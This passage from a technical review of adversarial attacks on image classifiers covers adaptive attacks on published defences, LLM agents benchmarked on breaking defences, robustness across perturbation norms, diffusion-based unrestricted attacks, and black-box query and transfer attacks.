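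One of the 13 defences, from *The Odds are Odd*, was a detector that compared the model's logits for an image with its logits for noisy copies of it, and rejected the image if they differed too much. PGD tends to produce images that the model misclassifies with abnormally high confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise easily changes the answer. The detector picked up both patterns, and *The Odds are Odd* reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

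Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. In their final attack, they also averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise (expectation over transformation), and the detector caught none. The developers had used the same averaging in their own tests, but with a loss that still produced overconfident images.

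This attack would probably work less well if the classifier behind the detector were adversarially trained, because it is hard to make such a model produce the logits of a different class. But Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a new idea to adversarial training often made models less robust than adversarial training alone, though several papers had claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. This can happen when the new component hampers the attack used in training, so the model learns from poor adversarial examples.

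Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks* challenged this a year later, with some success. Its program tries combinations of known attacks, losses and changes to the network, including the removal of whole layers. Its largest gain came on an adversarially trained model that rejects low-confidence inputs. The model's robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack and 36.9% under its developers' own adaptive attack. The program's best sequence of eight attacks lowered it to 26.87%. But the program can only recombine techniques that people have put into it, and its developers expected human experts to keep inventing new ones.

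### AI agents that write attacks

A language model that can read a paper and write code might do the rest of the work of breaking a defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from research papers and 24 from a self-study course whose creators had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse. An agent received the defence's source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images that fooled the defended model.

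An agent broke a defence if it pushed robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy. By that standard, nobody has broken the CIFAR-10 checkpoint by Mądry et al., although its robust accuracy of 44.04% is only just above the 43.57% threshold. A perfect score on the benchmark may be impossible if some of the defences are equally sound. The collection contains few adversarially trained models, however, because Carlini and colleagues left out most variants of adversarial training as too similar to need different attacks.

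The agents worked through four steps. The table shows how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the paper's first version, got with the 51 research defences.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

The first step is mostly ordinary programming, and old code made it difficult. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version did not contain.

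After that, gradient masking was the main obstacle. For one defence, an agent replaced a component that blocked gradients with a substitute whose gradient came from summing the pixel values. This gave the attack a gradient, but not a useful one. When an iterative attack failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help much.

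In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the course exercises, while the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke nearly as many exercises as Opus 4 (75%) but only 13% of the research defences, so much of the difficulty evidently lay in handling messy research code. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Current models are much better at long programming tasks and would probably break more.

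### What the surviving claims had in common

Claims were most likely to hold when the developers had changed only the training, not the network itself. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks* tests five such models from near the top of RobustBench. Its search program measured robust accuracy within 0.08 points of AutoAttack's figure for each one. The ten defences on which it clearly beat AutoAttack all had something extra, such as a detector, random behaviour or a component that masked gradients.

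Pang and colleagues trained two models with a new loss in place of the usual cross-entropy, and the results fit the same pattern. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of the model without adversarial training from a reported 31.4% to zero, and that of the adversarially trained model from 55.0% to 43.48%. The networks differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but the remaining robustness probably came from the adversarial training.

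Feature scattering and bilateral training did not modify the network, but their robustness claims still collapsed. Their developers could have found the problem by attacking with a second loss function. The cross-entropy attack gives a result less than 2.5 points above the current figure for the three models at the top of this section's first table, but more than 22 points above it for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning and bilateral training.

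Unusually high clean accuracy was another warning sign at the time. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models with robustness claims at 8/255. All seven with clean accuracy above 89.9% lost more than 15 points of robust accuracy, while 16 of the other 18 lost less than six. High clean accuracy is no longer a warning sign, because developers now have far more training images. The Bartoldson model's clean accuracy is well above 89.9%, and its robustness claim has held so far.

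Thorough testing by the developers also helped claims hold up, as with the model whose developers had used 180 restarts of PGD. Later, the developers of eleven models on RobustBench ran both AutoAttack and the MultiTargeted attack before publishing. For all eleven, the lowest known robust accuracy on the leaderboard is still the figure the developers reported.

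## Attacks with changes the model was not trained against

The robustness claims that have held up cover one kind of change to an image, usually an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. A model can meet such a claim and still misclassify images that have been changed in other ways but remain clearly recognisable.

### Why robustness in one norm need not carry over

Training against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 prepares a model for attacks that may change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, but none by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ1 budget of 12 instead limits the sum of the changes to 12. An attacker could use it to move twelve values from 0 to 1, about 32 times as far as any value moved in training. If the attacker changed each value by only 0.031, the budget would cover about 382 values, an eighth of the image.

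Robustness to ℓ∞ changes guarantees robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes only when those changes are tiny. A change with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 size of at most 0.031 moves no single value by more than 0.031, so it is also within the ℓ∞ budget. For larger changes, robustness depends on which features the model has learned to use.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove for an artificial task that robustness in two norms can even require opposite things of a model. Each input in the task consists of one strong value and 10,000 weak ones. The strong value is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, but has the wrong sign in 5% of cases. The weak values average +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with random noise added to each at a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that reads only the strong value is right 95% of the time, while one that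 adds up the weak values is right about 98% of the time because most of the noise cancels out.

An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value by 0.04 reverses the sign of the weak values' average, which cuts the adding classifier's accuracy to about 2% but hardly changes the strong value. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong value from +1 into −1, which defeats the other classifier. This attacker can shift the sum of the weak values, which averages 200, by only 2.

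Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can withstand both attacks. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Real images are far more complicated, so the proof shows only that robustness to one attack can conflict with robustness to another.

### Results for released models

Scionis and colleagues attacked the 30 released models in their study in every norm, including norms the developers had not trained against. The table shows robust accuracy under their largest ensemble of attacks. Several models go by their first developer's name, and both Rade models use the ResNet-18 architecture.

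| Model | Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, budgets 12, 0.5 and 8/255** | | | | |
| Gowal et al. | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Rade | ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Jiang | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| **ImageNet, budgets 40, 3.0 and 4/255** | | | | |
| Salman et al. | ℓ∞ | 3.2% | 1.6% | 39.6% |
| Chen | ℓ∞ | 8.1% | 4.8% | 45.3% |
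| Debenedetti | ℓ∞ | 36.1% | 25.6% | 46.1% |
| Singh et al. | ℓ∞ | 40.7% | 31.3% | 51.3% |

The claim for the Salman checkpoint covers only ℓ∞ changes, against which its robust accuracy is still 39.6%. The 1.6% was measured with changes outside that claim.

The losses vary widely between norms and between models. The Gowal model's robust accuracy is four points lower in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞, but 59 points lower in ℓ1. The Chen and Debenedetti models are within a point of each other in ℓ∞, but the Debenedetti model is about five times as robust in ℓ2.

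The two Rade models give the cleanest evidence that the training norm matters. The model trained against ℓ2 attacks is 13 points less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but 39 points more robust to ℓ1 attacks.

### Comparing budgets in different norms

A low score in another norm might mean that the model is weak there, or just that the perturbation budget is large. No conversion between budgets in different norms would show which.

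A rough way to compare the ℓ2 tests is to divide each ℓ2 budget by the ℓ2 size of a change that moves every value by the full ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10 that size is 1.74, so the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 29% of it. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph it is 6.1, so the budget of 3.0 is 49% of it. By this measure the ℓ2 test is harder on ImageNet, which may partly explain why the Gowal model does so much better against ℓ2 attacks than the Salman model.

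The same check is misleading for ℓ1. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ1 size of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget of 12. Attacks within that smaller budget still do the most damage to the ℓ∞ models, because an attacker can concentrate the change on a few values.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) score a model by comparing it with networks adversarially trained against the attack being tested. For each attack type and budget, they train such networks and record the best robust accuracy any of them reaches. They then choose six budgets per attack type so that these best accuracies roughly follow those for ℓ∞. A model's score is the sum of its accuracies at the six budgets, divided by the sum of the best accuracies and multiplied by 100. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as if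 its developers had known the attack in advance.

Testing at several attack sizes helps avoid overestimating a model's robustness. One of the researchers' ℓ2-trained models seemed to resist a warping attack well at small sizes, but larger ones showed that its robustness had not carried over. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a short account of the research, recommends testing across the widest range of sizes at which people can still recognise the image. One limitation of the scores is that they depend on how well people could train a ResNet-50 in 2019, so better training against one type of attack would change the scores for that type.

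### An early attack on the MNIST model

The choice of norm was already in dispute during the first public challenge. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, objected that its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 was unrealistic and did not match what people see. They attacked the released MNIST model with the elastic-net attack, which minimises

c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

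Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and f is a penalty that is lowest once the model scores a wrong class highest by a chosen margin. The constant c weights the penalty, and β weights the ℓ1 term. When β is zero, this is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. A larger β favours larger changes to fewer pixels.

Sharma and Chen computed the changes on three ordinary networks with the same architecture and then tried them on the robust model, without using its gradients. The table gives their results on 1,000 test digits when any wrong answer counted as a success. The sizes of the changes are averages over the images on which the attack succeeded.

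| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, medium margin | 94.5% | 34.3 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net, larger margin | 99.6% | 57.7 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 0.80 |

An ℓ1 size of 34.3 is equivalent to switching about 34 of the 784 pixels from black to white. PGD spread its changes over the whole image and needed nearly eight times as much total change, which left obvious noise. Both attacks went far beyond the 0.3 limit, so neither contradicts what Mądry and colleagues claimed. The elastic-net results show that a digit can stay readable even when the ℓ∞ change is large.

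Training with a larger ℓ∞ budget would not have solved the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the model with a budget of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered digits. That is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network probably classified every image as a 1. With a budget of 0.5 or more, no model could reliably classify the digits, because the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey.

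Tramèr and Boneh later found out how such a model resists ℓ∞ attacks. In one they trained with the same architecture, the first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about the training budget. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, and an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them above that threshold, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can by concentrating the change on a few pixels.

The threshold also masks the model's gradients from ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, because a small change below it does not affect the output. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) attacked an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with gradient-based and gradient-free methods. The network's robust accuracy was 90.3% against ℓ∞ attacks, 13.6% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, and 4.2% against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 10.

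### Changes that no norm captures

Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many of its colour values by far more than eight steps. The change is very large when measured by a norm, even though people see the same photograph.

Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had 5.9% accuracy against the worst of these. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 had about 9%, compared with 71.0% against ℓ∞ changes. When the attacker could choose either a rotation and shift or an ℓ∞ change for each image, accuracy was 8.7%.

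Kang and colleagues built attacks that imitate weather and image processing. Their fog attack starts from a standard algorithm for drawing fog and uses gradients to choose the pattern that misleads the model most. The elastic attack shifts every pixel slightly, smooths the shifts so that the picture bends without tearing, and optimises them in the same way. Others add snowflakes or striped noise, or alter the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use.

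They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one or two types of attack. The table shows scores for some of these networks on the scale described above. The last column gives the average score against six attacks not used to train these networks: fog, snow, elastic, JPEG, striped noise and ℓ1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score in ℓ∞ | Average score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
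| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks it did not include. As the ℓ∞ training budget increases to 4/255, robustness to both ℓ∞ and other attacks rises. From 4/255 to 16/255, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks keeps rising, but average robustness to the other attacks falls. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network fits too closely to ℓ∞ changes, which reduces its robustness to other attacks. They recommend ℓ2 training as the baseline.

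In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks and chose eight for a new version of their benchmark, ImageNet-UA. One of these, kaleidoscope, lays polygons over the picture and optimises their colours and edges. The researchers also ran a study with human viewers to check that the images keep their meaning at the chosen attack strengths. The table gives plain robust accuracy this time. ConvNeXt is the convolutional design that Singh and colleagues also used, and DINOv2 is a large transformer trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training.

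| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 27.7% |

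DINOv2 has the highest average, although it is weak against ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training still helps here, raising the average for ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 10% or more. But a larger model with better general training can gain as much without it and keep its clean accuracy.

### Colour changes and diffusion models

"Unrestricted" attacks set no numerical limit on how much the picture changes, and require only that it still look natural and show the same thing. The usual reason for them, given in *ScoreAdv* (2025), is that norms on colour values are a poor measure of how similar two pictures look to people.

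Changing an image's colours is the simplest case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack that shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images but preserved their brightness, which could reduce a convolutional network's accuracy to below 10%.

In their own experiments, they fine-tuned three ResNet-50s on photographs, half of which had a semi-transparent geometric pattern drawn over them. The training carried over to patterns with new shapes but not new colours. Six people identified such images correctly more than 93% of the time, even at the strongest setting. This training was easier than adversarial training because the patterns were fixed rather than recomputed against each network, but the result again depends on how closely a new change resembles those used in training.

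Recent attacks use diffusion models to keep the altered image realistic. *ScoreAdv* shifts the unfinished image after each denoising step as the diffusion model turns noise into an image. The shift follows the target classifier's gradient towards the class the attacker wants. The next denoising step then smooths away whatever looks unnatural.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, start from an existing photograph and work on a surrogate model, a classifier that stands in for the real target:

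1. An encoder compresses the photograph into a latent code, a smaller set of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild it.
2. The program runs the diffusion process forwards for a number of steps, which adds noise to the code.
3. It splits the code into coarse and fine detail and adds an adjustable change to the coarse part only.
4. It removes the noise again, decodes the picture and shows it to the surrogate.
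5. It follows the surrogate's gradient back through all these steps to improve the change, and repeats.

The coarse part holds the overall structure and shapes of objects. Pan and colleagues expect different classifiers to rely on the same shapes, so a change there should fool more of them. It also leaves fewer visible artefacts than a change to fine detail. Earlier attacks of this type had to store every denoising step to compute the gradient, which used so much memory that they often ran only about a tenth of the diffusion steps. Each step in *IDATA* is exactly reversible, so the program can recompute the intermediate results instead of storing them.

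Without a budget, these attacks have no robust accuracy in the usual sense. Their success rate depends on how much distortion the attacker considers natural, and that threshold may differ between papers.

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports results for an adversarially trained vision transformer with a ConvStem against two older colour attacks, cAdv and SAE. The model misclassified 8.4% of unaltered images, 20.6% after cAdv, and 38.9% after SAE. The paper concludes that existing defences "remain ineffective" against unrestricted attacks, which is too strong for these two, since the model still classified most of the images correctly. However, the attacker computed the changes on a different transformer, and they would probably have been more effective with access to the model's own weights.

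### Training on several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train against every kind of change. The objective stays the same, except that the attacker may choose from the union of several budgets. Tramèr and Boneh tried two simple ways to do this, both of which run a separate attack for each type of change. The "max" version trains only on the result with the highest loss, and the "avg" version trains on all of them.

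Maini and colleagues combine the norms inside a single attack. At each step, the attack computes one candidate move for each of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, pulls each back within its own budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next step starts from there, so an attack can begin with an ℓ1 move and continue with an ℓ∞ one.

The table shows their original CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 12, 0.5 and 0.03. In the last column, the attacker may use any of the three norms on each image. The bottom row shows Scionis and colleagues' 2026 results for the model.

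| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 16.0% | 57.3% | 50.7% | 15.6% |
| Max | 81.0% | 39.4% | 61.7% | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Combined attack | 81.1% | 53.0% | 64.3% | 48.0% | 47.0% |
| Combined attack, 2026 result | | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | at most 36.0% |

At first, the trade-off from training on the combined attack seemed small. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it reduced clean accuracy by about two points and accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks by three, and it raised accuracy against ℓ1 attacks by 37 points.

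The later attacks lowered the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ figures by 12 or 13 points. The 2026 test used a slightly larger ℓ∞ budget (8/255, or about 0.0314), but that can explain only a small part of the difference. Maini and colleagues' claim covers these attacks, so the results count against it. The model still has substantial robustness in all three norms, but it lost about four times as much as the best single-norm models from the same period.

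Some newer models trained against a single norm are now more robust than the Maini model, which was trained against all three. The Rade model, also a ResNet-18, was trained only against ℓ2 changes but is more robust in all three norms, with robust accuracies of 43.6%, 77.1% and 44.0%. The Jiang model, trained only against ℓ1, is well ahead of the Maini model in ℓ1, slightly ahead in ℓ2 and level in ℓ∞. In 2019, Maini and colleagues could not get ℓ1 training to work on its own. Their attempt had 7.9% robust accuracy in ℓ1 once they included attacks that do not use gradients. These comparisons mix the choice of norm with other improvements in training since 2019, so they do not show that multi-norm training is a bad idea. Current training methods applied to all three norms might do better still.

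Training one model against several types of attack has other drawbacks. Tramèr and Boneh found that such a model usually misclassified an extra 5 to 10% of images compared with separate models for each type. Their training time also grew in proportion to the number of types. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces the computation by training on one randomly chosen attack type at each step instead of all of them.

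An attacker can also combine types of change that the model was trained against only separately. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model on both ℓ∞ changes and rotations with shifts, and it had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one or the other. When the attacker could divide the allowed change between the two, accuracy fell to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had a much smaller effect, reducing another model's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that mixing two norms gives no advantage against a linear classifier.

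Adding a norm to training also does little against attacks that are still missing from it. When Kang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, the best average score against their six other attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9, and the computation doubled.

### Judging a model by its own claim

Developers can reply that a model should be judged on the threat model they stated. Maini and colleagues point out that defences are generally not meant to work outside it. The reply is fair when the aim is to check a published figure or compare two training methods. Both need a fixed set of allowed changes, because otherwise a critic could reject any claim by inventing another distortion.

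An ℓ∞ figure is not good evidence that a system is safe to deploy. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers. The advert has to look right to customers, but the advertiser has no reason to keep each colour value within eight steps of the original. A developer who expects such opponents needs results for the changes those opponents are likely to make.

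The reply also does not cover cases where a better score on the stated threat model comes with worse robustness to other attacks. In the experiments above, raising the ℓ∞ training bound from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average score against the other attacks by about five. Someone who compared only the ℓ∞ scores would choose the model that is weaker, on average, against the other attacks.

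## Attacks computed without the target's weights

Many image classifiers run on a server that returns only labels or probabilities, so an attacker cannot compute their gradients. The attacker can still find adversarial examples in two ways. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the model, watches the output and keeps the changes that help. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, then tries it on the target.

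### Query attacks

Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, is a typical query attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search:

1. The program queries the model and computes the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class.
2. It picks a square at a random position in the image and sets the change to every colour value inside it to +ε or −ε.
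3. It queries the model again. If the margin has shrunk, it keeps the new square, and otherwise it discards it.
4. It repeats this with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

For example, suppose the correct class scores 9 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 7, a margin of 2. If a square changes the scores to 8.6 and 7.1, the margin falls to 1.5 and the program keeps the square. If the next square changes them to 8.8 and 7.0, the margin would rise to 1.8, so the program drops it.

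Each change Square Attack makes uses the full budget, as the best ℓ∞ change to a linear classifier does. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters process small patches of neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet, the attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. Gradient masking cannot stop it, but it may need thousands of queries for one image, which a server's owner could notice or limit.

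Some servers return only a label, so an attacker has no margin to follow. The SignFlip attack starts with a change to the input that already fools the model but is too large. It shrinks the change, reverses the sign of a few randomly chosen entries, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong.

### Models trained to resist transferred attacks

The first well-known robust ImageNet models were meant to resist only transfer attacks. They were developed in response to a problem with an earlier Inception v3 network that had been adversarially trained with a one-step attack. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that the network's error rate under this attack was 26.6% when the attack was computed with the network's own gradients, but 35% to 36% when it was computed on any of four other networks. Taking a small random step first raised the white-box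 error rate to 64.8%. The network had masked gradients, which one-step training can produce.

Ensemble adversarial training computes some of its attacks on other networks, which stay fixed, so the model being trained cannot weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues trained two Inception v3 models and one Inception-ResNet v2 this way. In each batch, they attacked half of the images with a one-step attack, computed either on the current model or on one of two or three fixed networks.

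"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tested each model with 20 transferred attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256. The worst of these raised the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet's error rate from 20.2% to 27.0%, compared with a rise from 19.6% to 44.4% for the normally trained version. The paper acknowledges that white-box attacks with several steps still worked. Its theorem on future transfer attacks applies only if they are not "much stronger" on average than the attacks used in training.

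The Inception-ResNet ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its developers then released the weights, and most of the final defences built on them.

#### Stronger transfer attacks

An iterative attack can fit its changes so closely to the surrogate that they do little to other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, reduced this problem by accumulating gradients over the run:

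gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The parameter μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. The attack worked best with μ at about 1, which adds up all the rescaled gradients so far. The accumulated direction changes less from step to step, which helps the attack avoid relying on weaknesses specific to the surrogate. With an ordinary Inception v3 as surrogate, momentum raised success against an ordinary Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. Against the three released robust models, success was still only 8% to 15%.

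Dong and colleagues then attacked six models at once by averaging their logits, and tested the resulting images on a seventh. The seventh was always a released robust model, and the six included the other two. The table compares the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused the model to misclassify. The first column is a rough conversion from the error rates in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which also count images the model misclassifies without an attack.

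| Target | Worst attack in its developers' test | Six surrogates, no momentum | Six surrogates, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | about 14% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | about 12% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | about 9% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

Later methods also transform the image during the attack, because a change that works on many versions of an image should depend less on the details of one network. Input diversity shrinks the image by a random amount and pads it back to its original size before computing the gradient. Other methods blur the gradient or mix in parts of other photographs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an entry that fooled the two Inception v3 models 62.76% and 58.11% of the time without using either as a surrogate.

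By 2022, attacks no longer needed robust surrogates to fool these checkpoints. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) uses four ordinary networks as surrogates and reports an average success rate above 98.6% across those four and the three robust models. Even if the attack fooled the surrogates every time, it must have averaged at least 96.7% on the robust models, so the claim that they resist transferred attacks no longer held.

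Researchers nevertheless kept using them as defended models, as *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) does. A high success rate against "defended" models in this literature may therefore be weak evidence of how well an attack works against models trained with PGD.

### How PGD-trained models hold up

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images and the standard budget of 4/255. All the surrogates were ordinary networks. The table shows five of the attacks. Two of them, BASES and TREMBA, combine surrogates with queries. BASES adjusts how much weight each surrogate gets, while TREMBA trains a generator of adversarial changes on the surrogates and then searches among its outputs.

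| Attack | Uses | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | surrogate | 57.8% | 1.5% |
| Input diversity | surrogate | 71.3% | 1.9% |
| BASES | surrogates and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| TREMBA | surrogates and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| Square Attack | up to 1,000 queries | 79.04% | 16.06% |

The 79.04% figure is less certain than the others. *RobustBlack* also reports a 79% success rate for Square Attack at 16/255 with twice as many queries, so the 79.04% may come from that setting. The 16.06% figure is for 4/255.

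AutoAttack, which uses the target's weights, succeeded on 43.84% of images against what appears to be the same robust model. An attacker without the weights who has only ordinary surrogates would achieve very little by transfer alone. With 1,000 queries per image, that attacker could expect to succeed a little over a third as often as AutoAttack. As with the public challenge models, keeping the weights secret protects this model much less if attackers can query it freely.

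Better-trained models also resist these attacks better. Against the Swin-L by Liu and colleagues, one of the most robust models in the Model Zoo, Square Attack succeeded on 8.65% of images, and none of the other black-box attacks succeeded on more than 1.7%. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has nearly the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But BASES succeeded against it almost four times as often as against the Swin-L (4.77% compared with 1.26%), probably because the attack's ordinary surrogate models resemble the ordinary network in the mixture.

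### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can also download a robust model and use it as the surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues replaced an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with a robust one, the momentum attack's success rate against the Swin-L rose from 0.51% to 8.94%. BASES reached 12.55% with two robust surrogates added, one of them a smaller Swin from the target's developers. That is nearly half the 25.98% that AutoAttack reached using the target's weights.

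In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested the effect on a larger scale, using 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They released all the models. They trained the robust versions with an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255, using "free" adversarial training, which saves computation by updating both the weights and the attack with each backward pass.

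In the transfer tests, attacks computed on small models from four architecture families were tried on both versions of eight larger architectures. The attack combines momentum with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over 20 copies of the image ranging from nearly black to full brightness. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the target's top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which its first answer is correct, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

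| Target | No attack | Ordinary DenseNet-121 as surrogate | Robust DenseNet-121 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DenseNet-201 | 64.10% | 46.60% | 6.85% |
| Robust ViT-B/16 | 68.15% | 54.50% | 21.50% |
| Ordinary DenseNet-201 | 74.80% | 8.45% | 11.95% |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | 83.80% | 53.05% | 34.60% |

Across all the pairs, robust targets averaged 48.09% accuracy when the surrogate was ordinary and 13.16% when it was robust. The fall to 6.85% does not refute a robustness claim, because the attack's budget was eight times the one used in training. The robust DenseNet-201 has only 9.71% accuracy at 5/255 when the attacker has its weights. The result shows that attacks computed on a robust surrogate can exploit this weakness without the target's weights, while those computed on an ordinary surrogate mostly fail to.

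#### Shared features

Awad and colleagues think that robust models are vulnerable to one another's attacks because they rely on the same features. They used integrated gradients to map which pixels influenced a classification. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. If all robust models rely on the same body parts, a change that disguises those parts should fool many of them, whereas a change to textures that only one network relies on should fool fewer.

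A few such maps are weak evidence, but Djilani and colleagues compared gradient directions, a related measure, on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Closely related ordinary networks can also share weaknesses, which would explain why attacks computed on the ordinary DenseNet-121 work so well against the ordinary DenseNet-201.

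#### Attacks on ordinary models

It is less clear whether robust surrogates help against ordinary targets. *Defense That Attacks* found that they did, on average, while *RobustBlack* found that they made attacks much less successful. The surrogates' training budgets may explain the disagreement. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) used checkpoints that Salman and colleagues had trained with different budgets, which let them vary a surrogate's robustness while keeping its architecture fixed. The table shows some of their results beside one from *RobustBlack*. All are success rates of momentum attacks on ordinary targets, though Jiang and Chen's rates also include images that the target misclassifies without an attack.

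| Test | Training budget of robust surrogate | Attack budget | Robust surrogate | Ordinary surrogate |
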